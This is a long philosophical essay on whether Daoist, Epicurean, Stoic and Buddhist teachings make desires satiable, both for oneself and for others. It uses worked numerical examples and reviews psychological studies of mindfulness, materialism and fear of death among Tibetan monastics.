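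The same chapter also describes a contented bird less favorably. A giant bird called Peng rises ninety thousand li (about thirty thousand miles) and sets off for the southern darkness. In *The Complete Works Of Chuang Tzu*, a little quail laughs at Peng and says that its own flight of ten or twelve yards is the best kind of flying. The storyteller remarks that this is the difference between big and little. The commentator Guo Xiang, writing around 300 CE, defended the quail by arguing that each bird does what suits its nature. On a more natural reading, the quail is content because it can't imagine what Peng is doing. The chapter seems to show that contentment can come from a narrow view as well as from a clear one.

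### Fasting and forgetting

The *Zhuangzi* describes two ways of emptying the mind, each in a story about Yan Hui, the favourite student of Confucius. Daoists often criticised Confucius, but in both stories he presents Daoist ideas.

In chapter 4 of the Zhuangzi, Yan Hui plans to visit a violent young ruler and reform him. Confucius warns him that the desire for fame ruins virtue, and tells him to fast. Yan Hui replies that he is poor and hasn't had wine or meat for months. Confucius explains that he means "fasting of the mind", in which Yan Hui stops listening with his ears, then even with his mind, and waits in emptiness for whatever comes. Yan Hui says that before he heard this he was sure he was Yan Hui, and that now there is no Yan Hui. He could then go to court without pushing a scheme or seeking a reputation.

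In chapter 6 of the Zhuangzi, Yan Hui tells Confucius about his progress. He says first that he has forgotten benevolence and righteousness, and some time later that he has forgotten rites and music. Finally he says that he can "sit and forget", by which he means letting go of his body and of everything he knows. Confucius replies that someone in this state has no likes or dislikes, and asks to become Yan Hui's student.

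Yan Hui goes further than Xu You, who still wanted a bellyful. At that moment he seems to want nothing at all. He has lost the standards by which he used to rank things, beginning with the moral ones Confucius was famous for teaching, without anyone arguing with him about whether wealth is good. We don't learn from the story whether his likes return afterward.

### Never-Enough and Knows-Harmony

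Chapter 29 of the *Zhuangzi* contains a debate about wealth between Never-Enough (Wuzu) and Knows-Harmony (Zhihe), whose Chinese names each contain half of the word *zhizu*. Burton Watson translates the second name as Sense-of-Harmony in *Zhuangzi*. Legge translates the two names as Dissatisfied and Know-the-Mean in the Chinese Text Project's *The Robber Zhi*.

The chapter may not be by Daoists in the strict sense. A. C. Graham's *Chuang Tzu* places it in a "Yangist miscellany", named after Yang Zhu, a thinker who valued his own life above wealth and power. The chapter also presents the opposing view. Before the debate, a bandit chief tells Confucius that people want beauty to look at, music to hear and flavour to taste. He says that even a long life lasts only a hundred years, and that sickness and mourning leave people only four or five days a month to laugh. Anyone who can't enjoy himself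 in the time he has, he says, doesn't understand the Way.

Never-Enough begins by saying that everyone wants reputation and gain. People flock to a rich man and bow to him, and their respect brings him long life, comfort and joy. Never-Enough suggests that Knows-Harmony doesn't pursue wealth because he doesn't understand its value, understands it but lacks the strength to get it, or is making a point of being upright.

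Knows-Harmony answers that such people follow the fashions of their time and have no principle of their own. They know what they are doing but not why. They could have an emperor's honours and still not escape disaster.

Never-Enough then argues that money buys beauty and power, as well as other people's courage, knowledge and virtue, so a rich man can benefit from qualities he lacks. Such a man commands as much respect as a ruler, even without a kingdom. Never-Enough adds that nobody needs a teacher to enjoy music or good food, because these desires are part of human nature, and that no one would give them up.

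Knows-Harmony replies that a wise man looks for more when he doesn't have enough, and doesn't think himself greedy. When he has enough he stops, because he has no reason to go on, and when he has a surplus he gives it away. He judges by a measure within himself. Xu You and others turned down the throne because they thought ruling would harm them, not to make a noble gesture.

Never-Enough says that anyone who keeps up a reputation like theirs has to punish his body and give up everything sweet, and is no better off than an invalid who lingers for years without dying.

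Knows-Harmony answers that the right amount brings good fortune and that excess does harm, above all with money. He lists six evils that afflict the rich man. Music and fine food excite his desires until he forgets his business, which is disorder. His passions weigh on him like a load carried uphill, which is suffering. Greed and soft living make him ill. He has more than he can use and still can't stop, which brings him shame and worry. He fears thieves at home and bandits on the road, so he surrounds himself with towers and moats and doesn't dare walk alone. When disaster comes, he would give everything he has for a single untroubled day, but he can't buy one.

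### Who argues better?

Never-Enough is right that people don't have to learn every desire. A baby likes sweet things before anyone has praised them. This is a serious objection to the *Daodejing*'s account of where excess comes from, and Knows-Harmony never answers it directly. But Never-Enough shows only that people naturally like music and good food, not that they naturally want them in excess.

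Knows-Harmony's six evils are weaker objections to wealth than they look. Shame and worry afflict a man who can't stop wanting more, so they count against greed rather than against having money. Illness comes from banquets, which a rich man can decline. Terror comes from owning things that others want to steal, but Never-Enough has already pointed out that money can hire brave men.

Suppose that worry about thieves reduces Ruth's satisfaction by 0.01 for each unit of grain she owns, so that her satisfaction from r units is now r/(r+1) − r/100. She is most satisfied with nine units, at 0.81. With ninety-nine, her satisfaction would be 0, the same as with no grain. If she buys a better lock and the reduction falls to 0.0001 a unit, she is most satisfied with ninety-nine. Her limit therefore depends on her lock, and if she could own grain without any worry, she would always prefer a little more.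 Someone like Amos, who values every unit at 1, would keep acquiring grain even with the worse lock.

So the list of evils has the same weakness as the Epicurean warnings about the burdens of wealth. Knows-Harmony's earlier remark is better. He says that a wise man who has enough stops because he has no reason to go on, which would be true even if there were no thieves. Never-Enough doesn't say what more gold would be for, beyond more of the same. Knows-Harmony wins the argument about where to stop, though he has an advantage because the dialogue was written by someone on his side.

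### Is unlearning a kind of reflection?

The *Daodejing* is critical of deliberate thought, so it isn't obvious that the preferences people form by following it count as idealized. In chapter 20 the speaker boasts of having the mind of a fool. Henricks gives two translations of a line in the Guodian version of chapter 19, one saying that people should get rid of deceit and the other that they should get rid of "deliberation". On the second reading, the poets wanted people to give up the activity that is supposed to improve their preferences.

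Other passages suggest that Daoist writers objected to only one kind of thinking. In chapter 33 of the Daodejing, people who know themselves are enlightened. In the Zhuangzi, Knows-Harmony criticises the greedy for not asking why they do what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that questioning conventional values opens the way to deeper reflection on what is natural. Ivanhoe, however, sees the Daodejing as a kind of therapy that works more through paradoxes and images than through arguments. If so, a poem about an uncarved block of wood might calm a reader without giving her any reason to be calm.

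If a villager remembers that nobody wanted green pebbles before the magistrate came, she has reflected on her desire and noticed something true about it, and this might well stop her wanting them. But people also have to learn to enjoy reading, and few would give up reading for that reason. The origin of a desire can make a person suspicious of it, but she still has to ask whether it is worth having.

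It is harder to count sitting and forgetting as reflection. The Buddha's cured leper remembered the fire and could compare his two conditions, but a person who has forgotten his standards can't use them to check whether he was right to forget them. The change may also not be permanent, since chapter 37 of the Daodejing tells rulers what to do when desires stir again in people who had lost them.

### Full bellies and no knowledge

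Later in Chapter 3, sages govern by filling people's bellies, strengthening their bones and weakening their ambitions. They keep the people without knowledge or desires, and make sure that those who do have knowledge don't dare to act. This looks like contentment through ignorance, which would make the people more like the quail than Xu You.

One defence is that "knowledge" here means the rankings that taught people to want things. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the advice in chapter 65 to keep people ignorant as one of the Daodejing's deliberate provocations. The Daodejing also praises the sage for seeming stupid, so it recommends to the people a condition that it admires in the wise. The ruler also has to change before the people do. In chapter 57, they become content with plain things because the ruler has stopped wanting fancy ones.

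Wang Bi's essay supports this defence. He says that discarding benevolence doesn't mean wanting to be unkind, and that wisdom achieves its purpose only when people stop making a show of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks everyone shares the same basic nature, so a farmer could in principle become a sage. The older commentary under the name Heshang Gong takes a less generous view of human nature. It says that a few people are born calm while the rest are driven by desire to varying degrees, so the ruler has to guide them by example and with policies that restrain desire.

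The Stanford Encyclopedia also allows a blunter reading, in which chapter 65 literally tells the ruler to keep people stupid so that he can control them. It says this would have been fairly ordinary political advice. The line about not daring to act fits this reading well, since a ruler who had only freed people from false values would not need to frighten the clever ones. According to chapter 36, the state's "sharp implements" should also be kept out of the people's sight, though nobody is sure what these were. Neither chapter 3 nor chapter 65 is on the Guodian slips, but that proves little if the slips are only selections.

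Even on the kinder reading, these people's contentment is weak evidence of what they would want if they were better informed. Nobody has shown them jade, so they haven't had the chance to find it dull. If the ruler must hide it to keep them calm, he evidently expects them to want it once they see it. A ruler who has a palace full of jade and doesn't care about it would be much better evidence.

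## Do these teachings limit only what people want for themselves?

Most of the arguments for wanting little concern a person's own life, such as her thirst or her fear of death, so they don't limit what she wants for others. A ruler who has stopped caring about jade may still care a great deal about whether his people eat. The four schools also had teachings about other people, which differed widely.

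### How many friends does an Epicurean need?

Epicurus held that what is good for a person is her own pleasure, so the limit he found applies to that pleasure. A man can eat enough bread to end his own hunger while his neighbour is still hungry. If the man already has all the pleasure he can have, he has no reason to share the loaf unless his neighbour's hunger somehow affects his own peace of mind. According to *Epicurus on Friendship*, Epicurus denied that people have a natural instinct of affection for one another, and he made no exception for parents and children.

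Yet he praised friendship more warmly than almost anything else. In *Key Citations On Friendship*, Kalosyni (2023) gathers his school's remarks about it. Several come from the Vatican Sayings, a set of Epicurean maxims that survives in a Vatican Library manuscript. According to Saying 23, every friendship is worth choosing for its own sake, although it starts from the benefits it brings. According to Saying 28, people should neither make friends too readily nor hang back, and they must run risks for friendship.

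Mitsis and Annas take Saying 23 as evidence that Epicurus wanted his friends to do well for their own sake. In *Is Epicurean Friendship Altruistic?* (2001), O'Keefe argues that he didn't. Epicurus based his claim that pleasure is the good on the premise that people seek nothing else for its own sake, so an exception for friends would undermine his whole ethics. The wording of the saying is also doubtful, because the manuscript has friendship as "a virtue in itself" and modern editors changed one word to get "worth choosing". Some of the Vatican Sayings also come from later members of the school. Cicero's Torquatus mentions a group of later Epicureans who thought that people make friends for advantage but come to love them for their own sake, as they grow fond of a pet or a home town. O'Keefe suggests that one of this group may have written Saying 23.

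On O'Keefe's reading, Epicurus valued friends because they make a person safe. Seneca reports that Epicurus thought a wise man wants friends so that somebody will sit with him when he is ill and help him if he is poor or in prison. Hired guards would be less reliable, because an enemy could pay them more. Epicurus says we need our friends' help less than we need confidence that they will help, and ataraxia depends on that kind of confidence.

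Torquatus also says that the wise man will feel exactly the same towards his friend as towards himself. O'Keefe takes this as a policy for making decisions. A man who keeps checking whether each favour benefits him will soon have no friends he can count on, so he does better to give their pains the same weight as his own, even though his aim is his own tranquillity. Cicero objected that it may be useful to *seem* a disinterested friend, but that nobody can be one without real affection. The policy does look hard to keep up without that affection.

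This dispute matters less than one might expect to the question of how much an Epicurean wants. Suppose he and his ten friends each need two units of grain. If he gives their hunger the same weight as his own, whether from love or from prudence, twenty-two units satisfy him completely. He may run great risks for his friends, and Diogenes Laertius reports that the wise man will sometimes die for one. His desire for their welfare can therefore be very strong even though the amount he wants is small.

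### A wall for strangers

One Epicurean cared about far more than ten people. Diogenes of Oenoanda (not Diogenes Laertius) was a rich man in a small city in what is now southwest Turkey. In the first half of the second century CE, he paid stonecutters to cover about 260 square metres of a public colonnade with Epicurean philosophy. In *Urbi et Orbi*, Smith (2026) translates the parts excavated so far and estimates that the whole text ran to at least 25,000 words.

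Diogenes tells his fellow citizens that he put up the inscription for their sake and not for his own. He is old and expects to die soon. He says he would talk to each person individually if only a few were in trouble, but most people suffer from false beliefs as if from a plague, which they catch from one another like sheep. He also wants to help later generations, since "they are our concern, although they are still unborn", and foreigners, whom he elsewhere calls foreigners only in name because the whole earth is one country.

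It is hard to explain this as a way of gaining security, since Diogenes didn't have long to live and people not yet born couldn't take care of him. His own treatise on ethics suggests another selfish motive. Arguing against the Stoics, he says that some causes come after their effects, such as praise after death, which people enjoy now because they expect it. So perhaps he enjoyed imagining his grateful readers. O'Keefe quotes the philosopher David Hume's reply to Epicurus, in which Hume says he feels pleasure in doing good to a friend because he loves him, "but I do not love him for the sake of that pleasure". A vain man could enjoy the prospect of praise without caring whether his readers got better. But Diogenes says that love of humanity moved him, and the only reason I see to doubt him is a theory that implies he was mistaken about his own motives.

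Some of Diogenes's phrases seem to narrow his audience. He says he wants to help people "of a suitable make-up", a technical term for those whose atoms are well arranged. In *Epicurean Philosophy in Open Access*, Roskam (2015) argues that Diogenes meant the wall as a whole for everybody, and that the narrower phrase describes the sort of reader who would work through a long treatise on physics. Roskam also connects Diogenes's outlook with Vatican Saying 52, in which friendship dances round the world and calls on everyone to wake up to happiness.

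So an Epicurean's concern could extend to the whole human race and still have a limit, because Diogenes wanted the same small things for strangers that he wanted for himself. He says that the body's wants are small and easy to meet. He doubts that everyone can become wise, but he describes what would happen if they did. There would be no need for city walls or laws, everything would be full of justice and mutual love, and people would take time off from philosophy to plough and dig for what their nature needs. If each person needed two units of grain, eight billion people would need sixteen billion units. That is far more than one Epicurean needs, but it is still a fixed amount, and the advice that goes with it takes the same work to carve however many people read it.

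### Hierocles's circles

The Stoics thought that concern for others is natural. They called its source *oikeiōsis*, the process by which a creature comes to treat something as its own. It starts with the creature's own body and, in people, later extends to their children and then, as reason develops, to people in general. Cicero's Cato says that shared humanity is reason enough for people not to see one another as strangers. He also thinks it wicked that some people say they don't care if the whole world burns after they die. He concludes that we should look after later generations for their own sake.

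Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century CE, pictured each person's mind at the centre of a set of circles. The smallest circle holds the body. The next holds parents, siblings, spouse and children, and the one after that holds uncles, aunts, grandparents and cousins. Then come more distant relatives, neighbours, fellow citizens and the people of nearby cities, and the largest circle holds the whole human race. He says a good person keeps trying to pull the circles inwards. He recommends starting with words, by calling cousins brothers, and uncles and aunts fathers and mothers. He admits that people feel less goodwill towards those less closely related to them, and asks only that they work to make up the difference.

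An ancient commentator on Plato thought this was hopeless. He said that nobody is as attached to the most distant Mysian, from what is now northwestern Turkey, as to himself. He is right about nearly everyone, but the attachment doesn't have to be equal to make a large difference. Ruth valued a unit given to strangers at only 0.001, yet she gave away every unit after her thirty-first. A Stoic who cared about a distant Mysian a hundredth as much as about herself would soon have no better use for her grain than sending it to Mysia.

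She wouldn't be unhappy if it never arrived, though. Food is a preferred indifferent for a Mysian just as it is for her. Suppose Clara, who lost the manager's job at her shipping office, now organises relief for a city in famine. She charters a sound ship with a careful captain, and a storm sinks it. Like the archer whose arrow the wind carries off, she has done everything in her power, and by Stoic standards nothing bad has happened to her. But people in the city are still hungry, and it is reasonable to prefer that they eat. So she should charter another ship, and a third if the second sinks.

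Clara is content, but her preference is far from satisfied, because while there are hungry people to feed, each additional ship is worth as much as the last. She and Amos would use the same number of ships and differ only in how content they were.

Epictetus advises in the *Handbook* that if you see someone weeping over a child who has gone abroad or a fortune he has lost, you should sympathise with him in words, and even groan with him if need be, but take care not to groan inwardly. Many readers find this chilling, but it may also be how some good nurses manage to come back to work the next day.

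Later in the *Handbook*, Epictetus limits what a person owes to others. When imagined friends tell him to get some money so that they can have some too, he answers that he will if they can show him how to get it and stay honest. When someone complains that his country will get no colonnades or baths from him, he says that it doesn't get shoes from the blacksmith either, and that it is enough for each person to do his own job. This limit would rule out robbing a granary or neglecting her duties if Clara wanted to make a fortune for charity, but it wouldn't give her a reason to stop at two ships if someone honestly offered her a third.

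The Stoics thought teaching was a better gift than food. Cato says that nature makes us want to benefit as many people as we can, above all by teaching them. If virtue is the only good, someone who teaches it gives a starving city more than Clara does, without needing ships. But the Stoics hardly ever produced a wise person, so the teacher is even less likely than Clara to finish the work.

### Whose suffering is it?

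The Buddha was discontented with his own good qualities until his awakening, after which he had nothing more to achieve for himself. Mahayana Buddhists admired people who refused to stop at their own liberation. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk and poet, wrote the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* as a guide for anyone who takes the bodhisattva vow to free all beings from suffering. In its eighth chapter, he argues that a person has no good reason to prevent only her own suffering.

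Śāntideva begins with fairness. Other people want happiness and fear suffering just as he does, so he asks what makes him so special. An objector answers that other people's pain doesn't hurt him. Śāntideva replies that the objector's own future pain doesn't hurt him now either, yet he protects himself against it. Leela, for example, packs a coat in the morning for someone who will be cold in the evening. If she says that she will be that person, Śāntideva answers that she is wrong, because what we call one person is a series of changing states, and the one who dies is not the one who is reborn.

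The objector then suggests that each sufferer should look after his own suffering. Śāntideva replies that the hand pulls a thorn out of the foot, even though the foot's pain isn't the hand's. He compares a person to a queue or an army, which is nothing more than its members, so there is no one to whom suffering really belongs. He concludes that we should prevent suffering wherever it occurs, simply because it is suffering.

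Early Buddhists used the doctrine of no-self to free people from desires such as Leela's need for applause. Śāntideva used the same doctrine to argue that she has no excuse for ignoring a stranger's toothache. As she learns this, she wants less for herself and more for everyone else.

The argument has a weak step near the end. The objector asks why anyone should prevent suffering at all, and Śāntideva answers only that nobody disputes it. But people who agree that suffering is bad usually think that it is bad *for* somebody. Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a pain without someone who is in pain. And someone who does come to believe that no suffering is especially hers might neglect her own instead of looking after other people's. Śāntideva sees this and replies that if suffering doesn't need preventing, neither does one's own, but this reply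 relies on his readers to go on looking after themselves.

Anyone who rejects the doctrine of no-self can still accept his opening question about what relevant difference there is between one person and everybody else. The question is almost as hard to answer if selves exist. A good deal of the argument could therefore still hold if we learned more about what a person is, although the part that depends on fairness alone is not particularly Buddhist.

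Śāntideva draws the practical conclusion by praying to become food and drink in times of famine and an inexhaustible treasure for the poor. In verse 10.55, he vows to remain as long as space and living beings remain, to dispel the suffering of the world. These beings include animals and the inhabitants of the hells, and any who die before he reaches them are reborn.

Framarin and Harris quote a verse in which he says that sensual desires never satisfy anyone and are like honey on a razor's edge, which is ordinary Buddhist teaching. He then asks how, in that case, anyone could have enough of good deeds, which are just as sweet and do no harm. He accepts that people are insatiable and encourages them to be insatiable for good deeds.

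He doesn't expect this to make a bodhisattva miserable. He answers the objection that compassion brings a lot of pain by saying that the pain is small compared with the suffering of the world. He says that trained bodhisattvas plunge into the deepest hell like geese into a lotus pool, and that their joy when others go free makes liberation for themselves alone seem insipid. Framarin and Harris also mention the joy he finds in giving and in other people's achievements.

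Śāntideva argues that if perfect generosity meant ending poverty, the buddhas of the past can't have had it, because the world is still poor. He concludes that it must be a state of mind, the willingness to give everything one has to everyone. A bodhisattva can reach that state even while poverty remains, just as the archer can shoot well and still miss. But a bodhisattva can always use another robe to give away, whereas a monk who is content with any robe needs only one.

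### Leaving the world alone

In the *Daodejing*, restraint applies to what people do to the world as well as to what they want for themselves. In chapter 29, as translated in *Laozi*, the poet says that people who try to gain the world and do something with it will fail. The world is a "spiritual vessel", and whoever uses it ruins it. Things sometimes lead and sometimes follow, and are sometimes strong and sometimes weak, so a sage avoids extremes.

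Readers have often taken this for indifference. The philosopher Arthur Danto wrote that in Daoism a person's concern is his own happiness, which has no logical connection with anybody else's. Kirkland disputes this in *Self-Fulfillment Through Selflessness*. He thinks that Danto read the wandering loners of the *Zhuangzi* into the *Daodejing*, and that the *Daodejing* has moral and political teachings of its own.

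Several chapters support Kirkland. In chapter 67 the speaker treasures loving kindness, frugality and never daring to put himself first, and says that the frugal can be generous. In chapter 81, sages don't accumulate things, and the more they give to others, the more they have. The sage of chapter 49 is good to bad people as well as good ones. Chapter 5 is harsher. Its sages treat the people as "straw dogs", ceremonial offerings that worshippers cherished during a rite and threw away afterwards. But the book is a collection, and it can contain both a warning against favouritism and a recommendation of kindness.

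The poets cared about other people, but thought that rulers mostly help by taking less and interfering less. In chapter 75 of the *Daodejing*, the people are hungry because their rulers take too much in taxes. A ruler who learns that he has enough can feed them by leaving them what they grew. In an essay on the book's idea of virtue, Ivanhoe says that once the ruler's calm has led people to drop their false beliefs and artificial habits, the ruler has nothing more to do.

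Chapter 80 describes the result, a small state with few people. They own labour-saving tools, boats and weapons but don't use them, and they keep records by knotting cords. Their food is tasty and their houses are comfortable. They can hear the dogs and chickens of the next state, but they grow old and die without ever visiting it.

Daoism is the only one of the four traditions that limits what the world as a whole should contain. But the limit rests partly on a prediction. According to chapter 29, grand schemes fail, which gives anyone who cares about the world a reason not to attempt them. Like Knows-Harmony's warning about thieves, which no longer applied once Ruth had a better lock, this warning wouldn't count against a scheme that reliably worked, such as a vaccine. And even under the most modest ruler, a flood can ruin the harvest, and then somebody has to bring in grain from outside.

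The poet of chapter 80 may also simply have liked small places. He doesn't say that larger states are bound to go wrong, and his villagers sound happy. But he doesn't explain why he wishes for only one such village, and some readers may think a second happy village would be as good as the first.

### Wants that can be finished

Some of the things people want for others can be fully achieved by removing something bad. A doctor who wants to rid an island of malaria has succeeded once the disease is gone. But someone who wants the island to have as many happy people as possible can never finish, because there could always be one more.

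Suppose Naomi has 1,000 units of wealth and her way of life uses 400. Fifty people in her district are destitute, and it would take five units to lift each of them out of destitution, or 250 in all. She wants to do this too, so her wants come to 650 units and she has 350 to spare. Then she studies with one of these schools and finds that she needs only ten units for herself. She cares about the fifty people as much as before, so her wants now come to 260 units and she has 740 to spare.

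In this case contentment has made Naomi much easier to satisfy without changing her concern for others. It can also let her satisfy a want she couldn't before. If the fiftieth person lives on a remote island and takes 500 units to help, Naomi would once have needed 1,145 units to get everything she wants, which is more than she has, but now she needs only 755, which she does have.

Now suppose she studied with Śāntideva and he persuaded her to care about 5,000 destitute people in other districts as much as the fifty in her own. Her wants would then total 25,260 units. She could still be fully satisfied, but it would take about thirty-nine times as much as it would have before she gave up her luxuries.

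The number of people in need also changes how she should gamble, even if her values stay the same. Suppose she has provided for herself and wants to help as many destitute people as she can, at five units each. A donor offers her either 500 units for certain or a coin toss for 1,100 units or nothing. If only fifty people are in need, the certain 500 helps them all, while the toss helps twenty-five on average, so she turns down the toss. If thousands are in need, the certain 500 helps 100 people and the toss helps 110 on average, so she accepts the toss. A want that can be fully satisfied therefore leads to the same choices as Amos's linear one until there is nearly enough to satisfy it.

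If Naomi also wants to create ever more happy lives, no amount of resources will satisfy all her preferences. Say that each new life costs five units and that she cares about only the original fifty destitute people. Before her studies, her 350 spare units pay for seventy new lives. Afterwards, her 740 spare units pay for 148. She uses all 1,000 units either way. By wanting less for herself, she has only moved 390 units from preferences she could satisfy to one she can't.

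The usual arguments for contentment don't apply to this last want. Epicurus pointed out that a full stomach can't get any fuller, but each new person has an empty one to fill. The four traditions don't encourage the want, either. The poet of chapter 80 asks for fewer people, and the Buddha taught that birth leads to ageing, death and grief. Lucretius asks how never being created would have harmed us, since someone who has never tasted the love of life can't miss it. He was arguing that the gods had no reason to make a world for our benefit, and his point also shows that Naomi wrongs nobody if she leaves the 148 uncreated. She could agree and still think the world would be better with them in it.

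A person who wants only to end suffering has a different difficulty, because a world with nobody in it contains no suffering. Śāntideva could answer that killing beings doesn't free them, because they are reborn elsewhere. Someone who doesn't believe in rebirth can't say this, but she might say that an empty world would lack happy lives, which are valuable. She then has to decide whether more happy lives would be better.

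## Do people who practise these disciplines want less?

Naomi, who needed far less for herself after her studies, is a hypothetical example. Psychologists can test whether practice has a similar effect on real people. They have run hundreds of trials of meditation, but few measured what the participants wanted. Most of the trials concern mindfulness, which psychologists define as paying attention to present experience without judging it. Teachers adapted mindfulness from Buddhist practice and often left out the ethics and the doctrine of no-self.

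The other schools have much less evidence behind them. In a 2021 trial, Alexander MacLellan and Nazanin Derakshan gave Stoic exercises to people who worried a great deal, and found that they brooded less afterwards. But someone can stop brooding about a promotion and still want it as much as ever, and trials of Stoic training have mostly measured mood and worry, not desire. Researchers have hardly tested Epicurean or Daoist exercises at all.

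### The gap between having and wanting

Brown, Kasser and colleagues (2009), in *When what one has is enough*, asked 221 British undergraduates how close their finances came to what they wanted and how acceptable they found the gap. Students who scored higher on a mindfulness questionnaire reported a slightly smaller gap (a correlation of −0.19, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation was −0.44 among 74 working adults in an American city and −0.18 in a national sample of 200 adults, which used a different measure of the gap. In both adult samples the relation held after the researchers allowed for income, so income differences alone don't explain it.

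Perhaps paying attention to the present helps people feel that they have enough. But people who aren't worried about money may also find it easier to pay attention.

To separate the two, the researchers followed 69 people through four-week retreats in California, where they meditated for ten to twelve hours a day. One group started a month after the other and answered the same questions while it waited, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the groups at random. The gap didn't narrow significantly more in the group on retreat than in the group still waiting. Over the whole study, the average gap across both groups fell from 3.13 to 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 7.5, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. People who became more mindful tended to report a larger drop, but this is also only a correlation.

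A month may be too short to change people who had already meditated for an average of thirteen and a half years, so their scores before the retreat are also informative. They averaged 3.13, which made them about as satisfied with their finances as the British undergraduates, who averaged 3.27. The working adults averaged 4.51, a much larger gap, but their households earned about half as much as the meditators'. If years of meditation had greatly reduced the meditators' desire for money, one would expect them to differ more clearly from the undergraduates.

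The questions also don't measure how much anyone wants. A woman who has and wants $10,000 has no gap, and neither does a woman who has and wants $10 million. Schopenhauer's fraction equals one for both. Asking whether the gap is acceptable raises another problem, because a good Stoic would accept the gap and still take the money if someone offered it honestly. A small gap is good evidence that someone is content, but weak evidence that their preferences are satiable.

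### Shopping, smoking and carbon

Questionnaires on materialism come closer to measuring desire, since they cover how much people care about owning things. *Meditating for the Planet* tested a mindfulness course adapted to sustainability on 60 university students and 71 employees. The course made participants more mindful, and they appeared to become less materialistic, but it had no detectable effect on how sustainably they shopped. *Mindfulness and sustainability* (Geiger, Grossman and Schrader, 2019), an earlier review of twelve papers, found little robust evidence that mindfulness courses change how people live.

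Someone can shop more sustainably without wanting less, for example by switching to organic cotton but owning just as many shirts. So the result on shopping is only weak evidence against the Buddhist claim. The decline in materialism is more relevant, but participants in a course about sustainability could easily guess which answers their teachers hoped for.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable here. In *A Longitudinal Experimental Study Examining How and Whether Practicing Acts of Kindness Affects Materialism*, Drążkowski and Trepanowski (2022) randomly assigned 122 women to spend three weeks doing either kind acts or acts related to studying. Materialism fell in both groups, and kindness made no difference to it. Without the second group, kindness might have seemed to reduce materialism. Something other than the practice could also explain the small drop at the Californian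 retreats, since the final figures have no comparison group.

The evidence is better for craving in the everyday sense, such as wanting a cigarette or chocolate. The psychologist Katy Tapper reviewed thirty studies of mindfulness and craving in 2018. Some found that mindfulness exercises reduced cravings, but she thought that part of the immediate benefit came from keeping the mind busy. Mental images sustain a craving, and a person concentrating on her breath has less attention left for imagining chocolate. Over a longer period, a craving may weaken if people repeatedly notice it without acting on it, as a habit does when it is no longer rewarded.

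Both explanations fit the Buddhist account of how attention interrupts a single craving, but neither requires insight into impermanence or the self, which Buddhists expect to stop new cravings from arising. A smoker might lose her desire for cigarettes in this way and still want a bigger house as much as before.

Few trials have watched people choose between money for themselves and something else of value. Le Houcq Corbi, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes*, did this with 82 people in Munich, most of them students in their early twenties. For 31 days, 42 of them did fifteen minutes of mindfulness training a day, while the other 40 took a course of the same length on topics such as sleep and diet. Before and after the training, participants chose repeatedly between receiving one to ten euros and making a larger cut in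 carbon emissions. At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out. If that decision involved a carbon cut, they bought emissions permits for that amount and destroyed them.

The researchers had predicted that mindfulness would make people choose the carbon cut more often. Instead, the odds of choosing it fell by slightly more than half in the mindfulness group and hardly changed in the other group. Someone who chose the carbon cut half the time before the mindfulness training would choose it about 31% of the time afterwards.

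If meditation had reduced these people's interest in money without changing their concern for the world, they should have moved in the other direction, as Naomi did when she had more to spare for others. But the rest of the trial doesn't fit the idea that mindfulness made them greedier. The same people could also divide ten euros between themselves and an environmental charity, and the training had no effect on how much they gave. It also didn't change how often they shared money with other people, although they became somewhat quicker to choose the selfish option. Each group had about forty people, and this was one surprising result among several tests, so it could well be due to chance.

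Two other comparisons give little sign of greener behaviour. In a trial that the Center for Healthy Minds describes in *Study finds mindfulness training may not be enough to increase eco-friendliness*, a slight increase appeared only when researchers combined the mindfulness group with a group that had taken a different health course. Ramstetter, Klackl and colleagues (2025), in *Meditation, Not Information?*, cite a comparison in which long-term meditators had greener attitudes than people who don't meditate but didn't behave more greenly. This second comparison matters because the Buddhist tradition recommends long practice, and students who do a month of phone exercises have little experience of it.

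### Six months of life

The most basic thing people want for themselves is to go on living, and the Buddha counted this desire as a form of craving. Buddhists say that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of whom were Christian or not religious.

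The monastics had learned the doctrine. Participants rated how similar they expected their future selves to be to their present ones, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. The Americans' average answer across a week, a year and five years was 79, and the monastics' was 6. Every monastic answered 0 when asked about five years. When asked what helped them to face death, 95% of the monastics chose the thought that no self stays the same anyway, compared with 9% of the non-religious Americans and none of the Christians.

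The researchers then asked 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, what would frighten them about dying in a year's time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the monastics' average fear of the destruction of the self was 5.74, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. The researchers had also asked thirty senior Tibetan scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and their average was 2.23. When the researchers included other fears, such as what would happen to one's family, the monastics were about as afraid of death as most of the other groups.

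In another question, participants imagined that they had a disease that would kill them in six months. A single dose of medicine would give them six months more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. Across ten versions of the question, the extra time the medicine would give the stranger ranged from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72% kept the medicine in every version, compared with 34% of the Hindus, 31% of the non-religious Americans and 26% of the American Christians.

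The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else in the study, yet most of them wouldn't give up six months of their own lives to give a stranger five more years. These answers are evidence against Śāntideva's expectation that the doctrine of no-self would make people less selfish.

Nichols and colleagues see no good reason to think that all three of the other groups exaggerated their generosity, which would have to be true if the monastics were only being more honest. The monastics may instead have believed that they could do more good with the time than a random stranger could. Buddhists also regard a human life as a rare chance to make progress, so a monk might value six months of study very highly. These beliefs could explain why the monastics kept the medicine, but not why they were so afraid.

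*Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of how Tibetan Buddhists die, says that Tibetans fear death because they understand it well, and that practitioners use the thought of it to combat limitless desire. If monks deliberately keep death in mind, some fear may be part of the training. But the thirty scholars also knew about that training, and they thought a good Buddhist should feel very little fear of losing the self.

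Nichols and colleagues prefer to explain the results by memory. A monk who remembers his first day at the monastery feels that it happened to *him*, whatever he says about the self in a debate. So he goes on believing, at some level, in a self that lasts until death. What he has really given up is the idea of a soul that survives it. A Christian or a Hindu expects to continue in some form, but the monk expects to lose the only self he believes in. (The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other groups did, so on this explanation they must expect the next life to belong to somebody else.)

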